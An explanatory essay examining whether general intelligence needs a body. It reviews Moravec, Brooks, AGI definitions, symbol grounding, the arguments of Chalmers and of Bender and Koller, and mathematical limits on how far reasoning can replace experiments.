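# Reasoning or Acting: Which Limits General Intelligence, and How Far One Can Replace the Other

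## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether such a machine needs a body. Some hold the embodiment claim, which is that a system that cannot touch, move or test anything will stay limited, however well it reasons. Others hold the reasoning claim, which is that a system with a good body and weak reasoning is more limited than one that reasons well but has no body, and that a machine that reasons well enough will find out how to act.

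Language models made the dispute more important. A language model is a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) calls this the dominant approach in AI. Such models answer questions, write programs and draw up plans. They have no body, which here means sensors and effectors (parts that move or change things) that connect a system to the physical world. Many of them act through a computer interface, by typing commands or clicking buttons, but such an interface is not a body in this sense.

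### Toddlers, soda cans and software

The best-known observation in this dispute comes from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was "difficult or impossible". Moravec attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Evolution has refined seeing and moving for a billion years, so people do them without effort and fail to notice how hard they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it works only because that older sensory and motor knowledge supports it.

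In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), on the site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard they are for people and for machines. AI researchers mostly discuss tasks on which the two differ, such as playing soccer (easy for people) and searching the web (easy for machines). They pass over tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, and predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will seem to confirm the paradox. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that machines could not master until deep learning transformed it around 2012. The objection undermines the paradox as a way to forecast which skills machines will gain next, but it casts less doubt on Moravec's description of the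 robots of 1988, which were worse than toddlers at getting around a room.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, drew a practical lesson from the same difficulty. Most mobile robots of the early 1980s built an internal map of their surroundings, planned a path on it and only then moved, which made them slow and easy to confuse. Brooks left out the map and typically gave a robot a stack of simple behaviours, each linking sensors to motors. The lowest kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and one above that sent it towards distant places, overriding the layers below when necessary. One robot, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices and collected empty soda cans. *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* describes this approach as one in which adaptive behaviour comes chiefly from direct physical interaction, without complex algorithms or internal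 representations. Critics took Brooks to be rejecting all representation, a reading he later addressed in a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*. The robots did surprisingly much with very little reasoning, but they did only what their designers had built into the layers, and nobody could give Herbert a different task just by asking.

In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni accepted that AI researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for that. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, because a program can observe it, change it and be affected by the results. Experiments there cost far less than experiments with robots. The reply separated the need to act from the need for a body, which Brooks's work had kept together. A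 language model that operates a computer is the kind of agent Etzioni had in mind.

### Two cooks and a bottleneck

Suppose a skilled cook is on the telephone with an unskilled cook in a kitchen, and together they want to make hollandaise, a butter sauce that separates if it gets too hot. The skilled cook supplies reasoning quality, which is how well a system draws conclusions, plans and chooses what to do from the information it has. The unskilled cook supplies the ability to act, which covers the range, speed and precision of the changes a system can make in the world, and also the observations those changes bring back. The skilled cook can ask for an intervention, but only the unskilled cook can carry it out. An intervention is an action that sets something to a chosen value so that its effects can be seen, such as turning down the flame to see whether the lumps stop forming.

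Suppose that tasters mark the sauce out of ten. The unskilled cook earns a 2 without advice and a 6 after five minutes of advice. Five more minutes raise the mark only to 6.5, because by then the cook knows what to do. The remaining problems are that the expert cannot see the pan and that the sauce separates before the cook can describe it and hear the answer. The delay between an observation and the response to it is called latency. A video call and a thermometer would have raised the mark from 6 to 8.

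The bottleneck is the resource that would raise overall ability most if the machine had a little more of it and the same amount of the other. In the kitchen example, the bottleneck was reasoning at the start and the ability to act five minutes later. Whether reasoning or acting limits a machine therefore depends on how much of each it already has. The two resources can be substitutes, where more of one makes up for less of the other, as when good advice makes a second attempt unnecessary. They can also be complements, where each is worth little without the other, as when an expert can't give advice because the telephone line is dead.

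Whisking is harder to place. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists motor control under "generation", the ability to produce outputs, and treats this as "at least partly" separate from deciding which output to produce. In a robot, the controller turns observations into movements, and it may be a program, a trained network, a language model or a person. Much of the argument about robots is over whether skilled movement depends mostly on drawing the right conclusions from sensor data or mostly on good hands and a lot of practice. Better reasoning should improve movement in the first case but will help much less in the second.

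### The strongest form of each claim

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) defend the embodiment claim in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*. They grant that machines have reached human level in many intellectual skills without a body, but deny that *general* intelligence can emerge that way. Their best argument is that a system cannot plan a route unless it knows which routes are feasible, which depends on headroom, how much weight the floor will bear, and whether the robot is the size of a child or a truck. They also argue that language only describes the world and leaves most of it out. This point belongs to the debate over grounding, the connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. Because there is no agreed test for AGI, they expect most careful researchers to remain unconvinced until an AI has run a robot in uncontrolled surroundings for a long time.

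Tan and Jaiswal anticipate the objection that avoiding obstacles and controlling motors is robotics and has nothing to do with general intelligence. They answer that the same reasoning would also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract planning. Early AI research worked on abstract planning for decades, and in their view the abstraction hid the hard parts of the problem. This answer is fair, but the rest of their case is less secure. The planning argument shows that a planner needs *information* about floors and ceilings, which might come from a survey or a video. Convincing researchers is also a separate matter from what a system can do. Their definition of embodiment allows a "physical or virtual environment", so an agent in a good simulator would satisfy it. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) reach a similar conclusion from psychology,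 attributing the present limits of chatbots to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness.

In its strongest form, the reasoning claim starts from the robots that already exist. Their arms and grippers can make many more useful movements than their controllers know how to choose, so a better controller would get more out of the same machine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes this side on what holds robots back. In its view the main bottleneck is transfer: most demonstrations show a robot that has had extra training on one task in one setting, and nobody should assume that the skill carries over to others. Robots are also three to ten times slower than people, but Epoch AI considers this less serious, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. (Against an eight-hour shift, that makes up for a robot two and a half times slower, and no more.)

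Supporters of the reasoning claim place their technical hopes in the vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large collections of pictures and text, then train it to produce movements as well. The model's knowledge of cups and tables from the internet should then help it clear a table.

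Much of the movement data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance while the system records what the cameras see and how the robot moves. In *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)*, Xue describes companies building "teleoperation factories" to collect these recordings, and argues that simulation can never fully replace them. When the company 1X launched NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, many people felt betrayed to learn that a person had been steering it in large parts of the launch videos, according to It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* Teleoperated videos are still evidence of what a robot's hardware can do.

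Teleoperation also weakens the reasoning claim somewhat. If a model needs thousands of hours of recorded movement, its ability to act did not come from reasoning alone, because people supplied part of it by operating robots. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says the pace of progress depends on the supply of good training data as well as on better models. Hardware is also a limit. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even a superintelligent controller could not make today's robots do everything people do, because the robots lack the dexterity. A defender of the reasoning claim can safely say at most that better reasoning, given enough data, lets a robot do whatever its hardware allows.

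### Acquiring, exercising, and having large effects

People who argue about bodies are often answering different questions, and it is worth keeping three of them apart.

- Does a system need a body to *acquire* general ability? The cook on the telephone presumably learned to cook in a kitchen. Someone who had only read cookbooks might give worse advice, or might not.
- Does it need a body to *exercise* that ability? The cook on the telephone can diagnose a separated sauce without hands, but cannot rescue it without somebody's.
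- Does it need a body to turn the ability into *large effects* on the world? A thousand dinners take stoves, butter and many hands, however good the recipe.

The answers can differ, since a system might need bodily experience to learn and then do well without a body, or it might learn everything from text and still wait for machines to carry out its plans. Bodily experience can also come second-hand, because people with bodies wrote the text that language models learn from. As for large effects, Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that a company can copy software but has to build robots. Tan and Jaiswal are mostly concerned with how a system acquires general ability, and Epoch AI with how it uses that ability, so both could be right.

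### What counts as general intelligence

The disagreement is partly about what "artificial general intelligence" means. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, meant systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, including running a mine or flying an aeroplane. The computer scientist Shane Legg, who arrived at the term independently in 2001, meant a machine that could do the *cognitive* tasks people typically can, and most later definitions follow his.

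Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of non-physical tasks. They write that being able to do physical work makes a system more general but should not be a prerequisite for AGI. Their definition therefore settles whether a system must be able to act physically to exercise general ability. They leave it to researchers to find out whether a system needs a body to acquire the knowledge for some cognitive tasks.

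Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) draw the line in the same place in *A Definition of AGI*. They divide intelligence into ten areas, each worth 10 percent of the score, and adapt psychologists' tests for people. They exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". The nearest thing to a physical skill in their scheme is moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately. GPT-4 scored 27 percent on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. A later model could score 100 percent without moving any physical objects.

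Other proposals centre on physical work. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested in 2010 that a machine should be able to enter an average American home, find what it needs and make a cup of coffee. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this test in its list of definitions. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador, Escola and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. They expect that once machines can match animals in this way, the remaining step to human-level intelligence will be much smaller. Their test allows simulated animals as well as robots, so the body need not be physical. Yoshua Bengio, one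 of the founders of deep learning, is an author of both the NeuroAI paper and *A Definition of AGI*, so the two kinds of proposal do not come from separate groups of researchers.

Some definitions of AGI leave unclear whether it requires physical ability. OpenAI's charter speaks of systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and much of that work is physical. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robots, since it closed its robotics team in 2021. This ambiguity makes it harder to agree on whether a system qualifies. When the writer Dean Ball suggested that the language model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and called for clearer milestones. A newer framework by Burnell and colleagues, three of whom (including Legg) also worked on *Levels of AGI*,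 goes further than that paper towards including physical abilities. It covers control of "a body or robotic actuators" but leaves touch for later.

Forecasters have had to define general AI more exactly. On the prediction site Metaculus, the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. A companion question about "weakly general" AI has no such requirement. In 2026 the median forecasts were September 2027 for the weak version and November 2030 for the full one, a little over three years apart. The full version also sets harder tests of knowledge and programming, so the robot requirement accounts for only some of that gap.

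## Philosophical arguments about whether thought needs a body

Philosophers argued about whether thought needs a body long before computers existed. Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image, while Plato held that people can think before they have senses or a body. Recent arguments are mostly about machines, and many of them conflate two claims that need different evidence.

The constitutive claim is that bodily processes are part of what thinking is, so nothing without a body could think. The body is like the butter in hollandaise, because a sauce without butter is some other sauce. The causal claim is that a body helps to bring thinking about, and may even be the only practical means, but a mind that came about in some other way would still be a mind. Here the body is like the whisk, which a blender could replace. One possible thinker without a body would refute the constitutive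 claim but not the causal claim, which is about how minds come to exist and how hard they are to make.

### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters with more unknown characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. People do decipher ancient scripts under similar conditions, but they already have a language and some experience of the world. Harnad was arguing against the theory that the mind is a symbol system, which combines tokens by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes.

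1. A pure symbol system has nothing to explain its symbols with except other symbols.
2. Symbols explained only by other symbols mean nothing to the system itself. Like the words in a book, they have meaning only for the people who read them.
3. The symbols in a thinking mind mean something to that mind.

So a pure symbol system is not a thinking mind.

The philosopher John Searle had drawn a similar conclusion in 1980 from the case of a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was more hopeful than Searle. Harnad sketched a way for a machine to connect words to things instead of only to other words. The machine would first store copies of the shapes that objects project onto its sensors, which would let it tell one horse from another. It would then learn which features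 reliably separate horses from everything else, so it could recognise a horse and attach the name to it. Once it had learned enough names this way, it could learn more words from descriptions. For example, a machine that recognised horses and stripes could learn "zebra" without seeing a zebra.

This solution requires a camera and a lot of practice at sorting what the camera picks up, but not a way to move around. Most words don't even require the camera, because the circle of definitions breaks once the learner has enough words from some other source. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how large that starting vocabulary must be.

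It is less clear whether the argument applies to language models. Harnad defined symbol systems strictly and excluded neural networks, and language models are neural networks. Even so, a model that has only read text seems to have the same problem as someone trying to learn a language from its dictionary alone. A passage in *Language Writ Large* (2024) argues that such models can handle words with great skill but have no independent way of connecting them to experience.

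### The floating man and the pure thinker

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers considers the argument that language models have no genuine thoughts because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He argues against the premise that genuine thought requires senses, starting from a thought experiment nearly a thousand years old.

In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna described a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought it obvious that this man would affirm his own existence while affirming nothing about his limbs or the outside world. If so, he is thinking without sensing. Chalmers points out that the example is imperfect because the man can still see, although he has nothing to look at, and he might feel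 the position of his arms or picture things in his mind.

Chalmers therefore replaces him with a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has no mental images and has never had any senses, including a sense of its own body. The argument has three premises.

1. People can coherently conceive of a pure thinker, for instance one that thinks only about arithmetic.
2. Whatever people can conceive in this way is possible, unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise.
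3. Nobody has found such a reason.

So pure thinkers are possible, and thought does not require senses.

Most of the argument concerns the third premise. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience, and others that all thinking consists partly of bodily processes or movement (the constitutive claim). Chalmers replies that the evidence supports a modest version of each theory, about some thoughts, but not the sweeping version, about all of them. Seeing red may well be part of the concept "red", but it is hard to find any sensation that is part of the concept "two". Lawrence Barsalou, a leading defender of the sweeping version for humans, allows that AI systems might have concepts with no sensory basis.

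The second premise is weaker than it looks. Before modern chemistry, people could conceive of water without hydrogen, though no such water exists. Thinking might likewise turn out to have a hidden ingredient that depends on the senses. Chalmers answers that a machine with everything except that ingredient would be doing something else, "schminking", which would be as good as thinking in most ways that matter. He admits that these arguments are far from conclusive. They are still persuasive for arithmetic, since it is hard to see what a sense of touch would add to the thought that there is no largest prime number.

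Arguments that thought needs no body are less persuasive for intelligence in general, because a thinker without senses or a body would lack the thoughts that a cook or a robot needs most. It could think "I exist", suppose that something outside itself causes its thoughts, and even entertain a purely mathematical theory of physics. But it could not fully grasp "red", "loud", "painful", "walking" or "dancing". It could not think about water or Barack Obama, because it has had no contact with either. Nor could it think "that pan is too hot", because it has never perceived a pan to call "that".

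The possibility of a pure thinker also does not show that anyone could build one. A perfect chess player is possible in the same sense, since it could look up the best move for every position in a table, but chess has more than 10<sup>40</sup> positions, too many for anyone to fill in the table. The floating man thought experiment avoids the problem of construction by supposing that the man comes into being with an adult's mind. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never learn to think. If he is right, humans need senses to learn to think, even though sensing is not part of what thought is. Thomas Aquinas similarly held that people need senses to think but angels do not.

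### The octopus on the cable

Language models are not pure thinkers, because they take in text and produce text. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), contains the best-known argument about what they can learn from that text. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

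The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say a lot. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, but the octopus cannot help.

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker uses it to communicate. They define understanding as getting from *e* to *i*.

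1. To learn meaning is to learn the pairs in *M*.
2. Text alone supplies the expressions and never the other half of the pair.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.

So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and a sensitive enough test will expose it.

The argument draws one conclusion about meaning and another about performance, and the second has held up badly. Bender and Koller tried the bear example on GPT-2, a language model of the time, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". None of the five completions they printed gave eight, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Later models do such sums easily. Developers now also train models on people's ratings and on the results of running code, and Bender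 and Koller accept that data that go beyond bare text in this way can carry some meaning. But they predicted that more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise, when it might also find general rules. The catapult and the bear are also odd tests of language, since many fluent English speakers would not know how to fend off a bear.

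Chalmers replies that a word can get its meaning through other speakers' use of it. Most people who think about Barack Obama have never met him. They picked up the name from other speakers, whose use of it goes back eventually to Obama himself, and that chain is enough to make their thoughts about him. A being that could only exchange text could use the same chain, so the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus has never come across one. This reply works for reference, but Bender and Koller also observe that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. A chain of speakers does not provide that ability, which someone would need to build a catapult with coconuts.

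Bender and Koller's octopus has an excellent body, with eight arms and good eyes, but it fails because it has no contact with the particular things that A and B talk about. Bender and Koller make this point when they discuss remedies, such as photographs paired with text and records of conversations marked for success. They also count bank accounts and computer file systems among the things outside language that people talk about. In another example, a model has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program run, so it cannot say what a program will output. The model needs a computer that runs Java, and a body would not help. Colleagues objected that GitHub also contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that these would give partial grounding to a learner that could recognise them.

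### Every known mind has a body

The argument from existing minds is simpler. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, presents it roughly as follows.

1. The only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies.
2. The complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees shades by evolution into the more advanced behaviour of humans, so intelligence in general seems to grow out of managing a body.

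So, they hypothesise, a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, also appeal to the fact that all known forms of intelligence are embodied.

Every known intelligent agent has a body, but this is almost no evidence that intelligence requires one. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Every evolved mind would have a body even if minds did not need one, because evolution works only on organisms. The number of intelligent species adds little, since the same process produced them all. All known intelligent agents also contain carbon and descend from a common ancestor, and few people think that general intelligence requires either.

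Bakshi treats human intelligence as a sample of one, and so counts a property as a requirement only if a system without it would fail to be generally intelligent in some important range of tasks. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what would happen to a mind without the property, which we cannot learn from a single example.

Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan's *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) offers a different explanation of why all known minds have bodies. Animals need intelligence because staying alive is a hard, lifelong goal in surroundings that keep changing. On this view, the difficulty of the goal produces the intelligence, and an equally hard goal in a rich digital environment could do the same, though nobody has shown that it would. This explanation fits the same facts as the claim that thought needs a body, so we cannot use those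 facts to choose between them.

Language models might offer a test of the hypothesis that general intelligence needs a body, since they are candidates for intelligence without an evolved one. Fellous and colleagues suggest that these models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. But unless someone can say how the two kinds differ in what a system does, no machine without a body could count as evidence against the hypothesis. Known minds do show that learning through a body can work, which is a good reason for engineers to try it.

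### Ripe bananas and unswept floors

Tan and Jaiswal make a causal claim, since they deny only that general intelligence can *emerge* without a body. Their points about planning and language lead to that conclusion only if bodily experience is the only way to learn what language leaves out.

The sentence "Pork belly can be eaten" leaves out the conditions that somebody has cleaned and cooked it and that the eater has no allergy or religious objection. A sentence that listed every such condition would be too long to use. An explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately rests on other people having eaten bananas of that colour without harm.

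The banana example also shows why a machine might not need its own body to learn such things. Somebody had to eat the bananas, but not necessarily the person or machine now giving the advice. Text can also hold much more detail than ordinary sentences do. A digital photograph, for example, is a list of numbers that can be written out as text. Chalmers therefore argues that two sufficiently powerful models, one trained on images and the other on the same images written out as text, should do about equally well on questions asked in words.

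Chalmers compares the text-only model to Mary, the thought-experiment character who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. If Mary is an ordinary human, seeing red for the first time gives her a new experience that may help her answer questions she used to find hard, but if she is a perfect reasoner, she could probably have answered them already. On this view, seeing is partly a shortcut, and it helps a better reasoner less. This relies on the strong assumption that Mary already has all the facts. If nobody has recorded a fact, such as the strength of a particular floor, even good reasoning about the existing text may not recover it.

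Tan and Jaiswal also argue by elimination. They say that neither superhuman chess nor wide book knowledge convinced people that a machine had general intelligence, so the missing element must be success in the real world. They wrote in 2023, when language models did poorly on tests of common sense. But even if something was missing then, it need not have been a body. Fellous and colleagues, who favour bodies, also say that language models lack long-term memory and cannot keep learning without damaging what they already know.

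In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that predicting text will not lead to AGI. A general intelligence must, by Spiegel's definition, be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. Spiegel argues that such problems cannot be turned completely into problems about symbols, whereas a model that learns to predict text learns rules about symbols. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and could then read the state of the board from its internal activity. Some people took this as a sign that language models form a picture of the world, but Spiegel points out that Othello, unlike sweeping a floor, can be done with pen and paper.

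Anyone who defines AGI by cognitive tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, can reject the argument's premise. The floor example also proves less than it seems to, because pen and paper fail to sweep a floor only for lack of physical equipment. A robot sweeper needs a camera and a brush, but its controller usually runs on an ordinary digital computer that takes in numbers from the camera and sends numbers to the motors. Its decisions are still computations over symbols in the broad sense.

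Spiegel's more serious worry is that a text model may know that a fridge does not fit inside an apple only because training has taught it special rules about which words go where. And because such models learn from concepts that people have already formed, they may never learn to form new ones. Spiegel thinks that joining separate models of text, images and movement would not fix this, and that learning should start from interaction with an environment. This is a causal claim about which methods will work, so the possibility of a pure thinker does not answer it, but experiments on what the models have learned could.

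### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept most of Harnad's argument but reject the conclusion many people draw from it, that grounding requires a body. They define grounding as tying symbols consistently to things in a reality outside the symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space, so they argue that an agent could have grounding without embodiment.

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.
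2. An agent in a digital environment can have all of these, provided the environment follows consistent rules and responds to what the agent does.
3. Such an agent has no body.

So intelligence does not require a body.

They argue that it does require grounding for everything except prediction. An agent cannot want anything unless some states of its environment are better than others, and it cannot learn what causes what unless it can act and see the result.

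They picture a language model that runs on a server, browses the internet, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain sum by a deadline. It might sell bug fixes or small programs, see which pays best and do more of that. The example is plausible, but the agent relies on a cooperative human to transfer the money, pass identity checks and get it through tests designed to keep bots out. The human follows instructions and contributes no ideas, like the unskilled cook on the other end of the telephone. So the example supports the view that an agent can think without a body of its own, but it doesn't show how much the agent could do without human help.

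The first premise can also be challenged. Ma and Narayanan draw their four properties from five published definitions of intelligence. In one of these, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". If that range includes physical settings such as kitchens, an agent that is competent only online is not very general. Ma and Narayanan reply that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, so an agent that lives online does not need a feel for physical objects. This reply is consistent, but it limits their conclusion to a narrower kind of intelligence than most people want from AGI.

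Another objection is that digital environments carry too little information to stand in for the real world. Ma and Narayanan answer partly with the sampling theorem, which states that a continuous signal whose frequencies all lie below *B* can be recovered exactly from 2*B* samples per second. Humans can hear sound up to about 20,000 cycles per second, so capturing it takes about 40,000 samples per second. The theorem addresses the worry that digital data are too coarse, but they could still be the wrong data. For example, a perfect recording of a sauce separating does not show what would have happened over a lower flame. A simulator could show this if its makers already knew enough about how sauces behave.

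Some of the remaining dispute is about what "embodied" means. Paolo and colleagues apply the term to anything that perceives, affects and learns from its surroundings, including a smart router that manages telecommunications traffic. They expect that language models that learned continually as personal assistants would be embodied agents "within a symbolic realm". By that standard, Ma and Narayanan's money-making agent is embodied. Tan and Jaiswal allow virtual bodies, and Fellous and colleagues allow simulated ones. All of them agree that an intelligent agent should learn by acting on something that responds.

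They still disagree about whether that something has to be physical, but Ma and Narayanan concede much of the causal claim. They accept that AI will probably arise first from embodiment, because a simulated world that is both complex and consistent is so hard to build. A machine could in principle learn from images and sound how objects fall and collide, but they call this extremely inefficient and grant that experience through a body may be the only practical way to learn it.

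## What mathematics says about replacing action with reasoning

Ma and Narayanan's concession leaves open how much experience good reasoning can replace. Mathematicians have found exact answers for some simplified problems, and these answers hold for any reasoner, however intelligent. The actions in these problems can be physical or digital.

### One bad jar among 1,024

A kitchen has 1,024 jars of cream. One has gone bad, and nobody knows which. A test strip turns red if it touches bad cream. Testing the jars one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. A cook who thinks first can instead mix a drop from each of 512 jars and test the mixture. Whatever the result, it rules out half the jars, so the next mixture needs drops from only 256. The cook finds the bad jar in ten tests, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024.

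Reasoning has replaced about 500 tests here, but the last ten are still needed because each test has only two possible results, so nine tests can distinguish at most 512 jars. A plan that sometimes finishes early must take longer at other times. For example, a cook who tests a single jar first and then halves the rest will average about eleven tests.

The general measure of this floor is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where each *p* is the probability of one possibility. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, describe it as the smallest number of bits needed to record which possibility is true. For 1,024 equally likely possibilities, it is 10 bits. A yes/no test supplies at most one bit, so no strategy can average fewer tests than the entropy in bits.

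Prior knowledge lowers the minimum number of tests needed on average. If there is a 50 percent chance that the bad jar is the one by the oven, and the other jars share the remaining chance equally, the entropy falls to about 6 bits. The cook tests that jar first, continues with halving only if it is fine, and needs about six tests on average. But the cook may know about the oven only because other people opened bad jars there and wrote it down, in which case their actions have replaced some of the cook's own.

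The minimum is ten tests only if the strip is reliable. If mixing dilutes the bad cream so much that the strip is wrong 10 percent of the time, each test provides at most 0.53 bits of information, and getting close to certainty takes at least about 19 tests. The procedure also assumes that one of the jars is bad. If none is, it will still identify one as bad by elimination.

The most important assumption is that the cook can mix the cream. Without mixing, each test checks one jar, and even a perfect reasoner needs about 512 tests. Guessing a lock's combination is the same kind of problem, because a wrong guess doesn't reveal whether it was close. Reasoning cuts the number of tests by a factor of fifty only if the cook can run the right ones. A better instrument, such as a strip with four possible colours, could supply two bits per test and find the jar in five tests. Helpers would shorten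 the wait without reducing the number of tests. The cook could number the jars in binary and prepare one mixture for each of the ten digits, and ten helpers could then run all the tests at once.

### Do lumps come from stirring?

Some questions have no answer in any amount of passive observation. Suppose a restaurant records how much its cooks stir each sauce (*X*) and how lumpy the sauce turns out (*Y*), both scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The sauces that cooks stir more tend to be lumpier. Perhaps stirring makes lumps, or perhaps cooks stir harder when they see lumps. Two linear models express these possibilities:

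- Stirring causes lumps: *X* = *A* and *Y* = 0.6*X* + *B*.
- Lumps cause stirring: *Y* = *A* and *X* = 0.6*Y* + *B*.

Here *A* and *B* are independent random influences that follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of 0. *A* has a variance of 1 and *B* a variance of 0.64. In both models, *X* and *Y* each have a variance of 1, because 0.6² + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is 0.6. The averages, variances and covariance completely determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models give every possible set of records the same probability. More records or better reasoning therefore could not tell the models apart.

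In a third model, which fits equally well, a hidden cause such as a hot flame makes the sauce lumpy and makes the cook stir. The models differ only in what they predict when someone intervenes, for instance by ordering a cook to stir two units more than average regardless of how the sauce looks.

| | Stirring causes lumps | Lumps cause stirring | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lumpiness in records where stirring was 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
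| Average lumpiness after someone sets stirring to 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average stirring after someone sets lumpiness to 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

The exact tie depends on the bell curves. If the random influences have certain other shapes and there is no hidden cause, the two directions leave different patterns in the records that a good statistician could detect. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that recovering the direction from observations alone always requires an additional assumption of this sort. They also cite the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that even complete knowledge of what people would observe is almost never enough to answer every question about what would happen if they intervened.

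Reasoning can do more when there are more variables. Suppose flame height and egg age are unrelated across all dinners, but among lumpy sauces, those made with fresh eggs usually had a high flame. If there are no hidden causes, we can conclude without intervening that flame and eggs both cause lumps.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to identify all the causal links among *N* variables. The experiments randomise variables, setting their values by chance. This cuts a randomised variable off from its usual causes, so the experiment shows what the variable influences but hides what influences it. For any pair of variables, an experiment that randomises exactly one tests whether that variable affects the other. If it randomises neither, it shows whether the two are directly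 linked but may not show which way the link runs. If it randomises both, it shows nothing about the pair. In the worst case, each pair needs two informative tests, at least one of which must randomise exactly one of the two variables.

If each experiment can randomise only one variable, *N* − 1 experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary, which means 1,023 experiments for 1,024 variables. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log<sub>2</sub> *N* + 1 experiments are enough, or 11 for the same 1,024 variables. The method resembles the search for the bad jar. The first experiment randomises half the variables, the second randomises half of each half, and so on until the experiments have separated every pair. The last round is pure observation. If each experiment can randomise at most 64 of the 1,024 variables, 63 experiments are enough.

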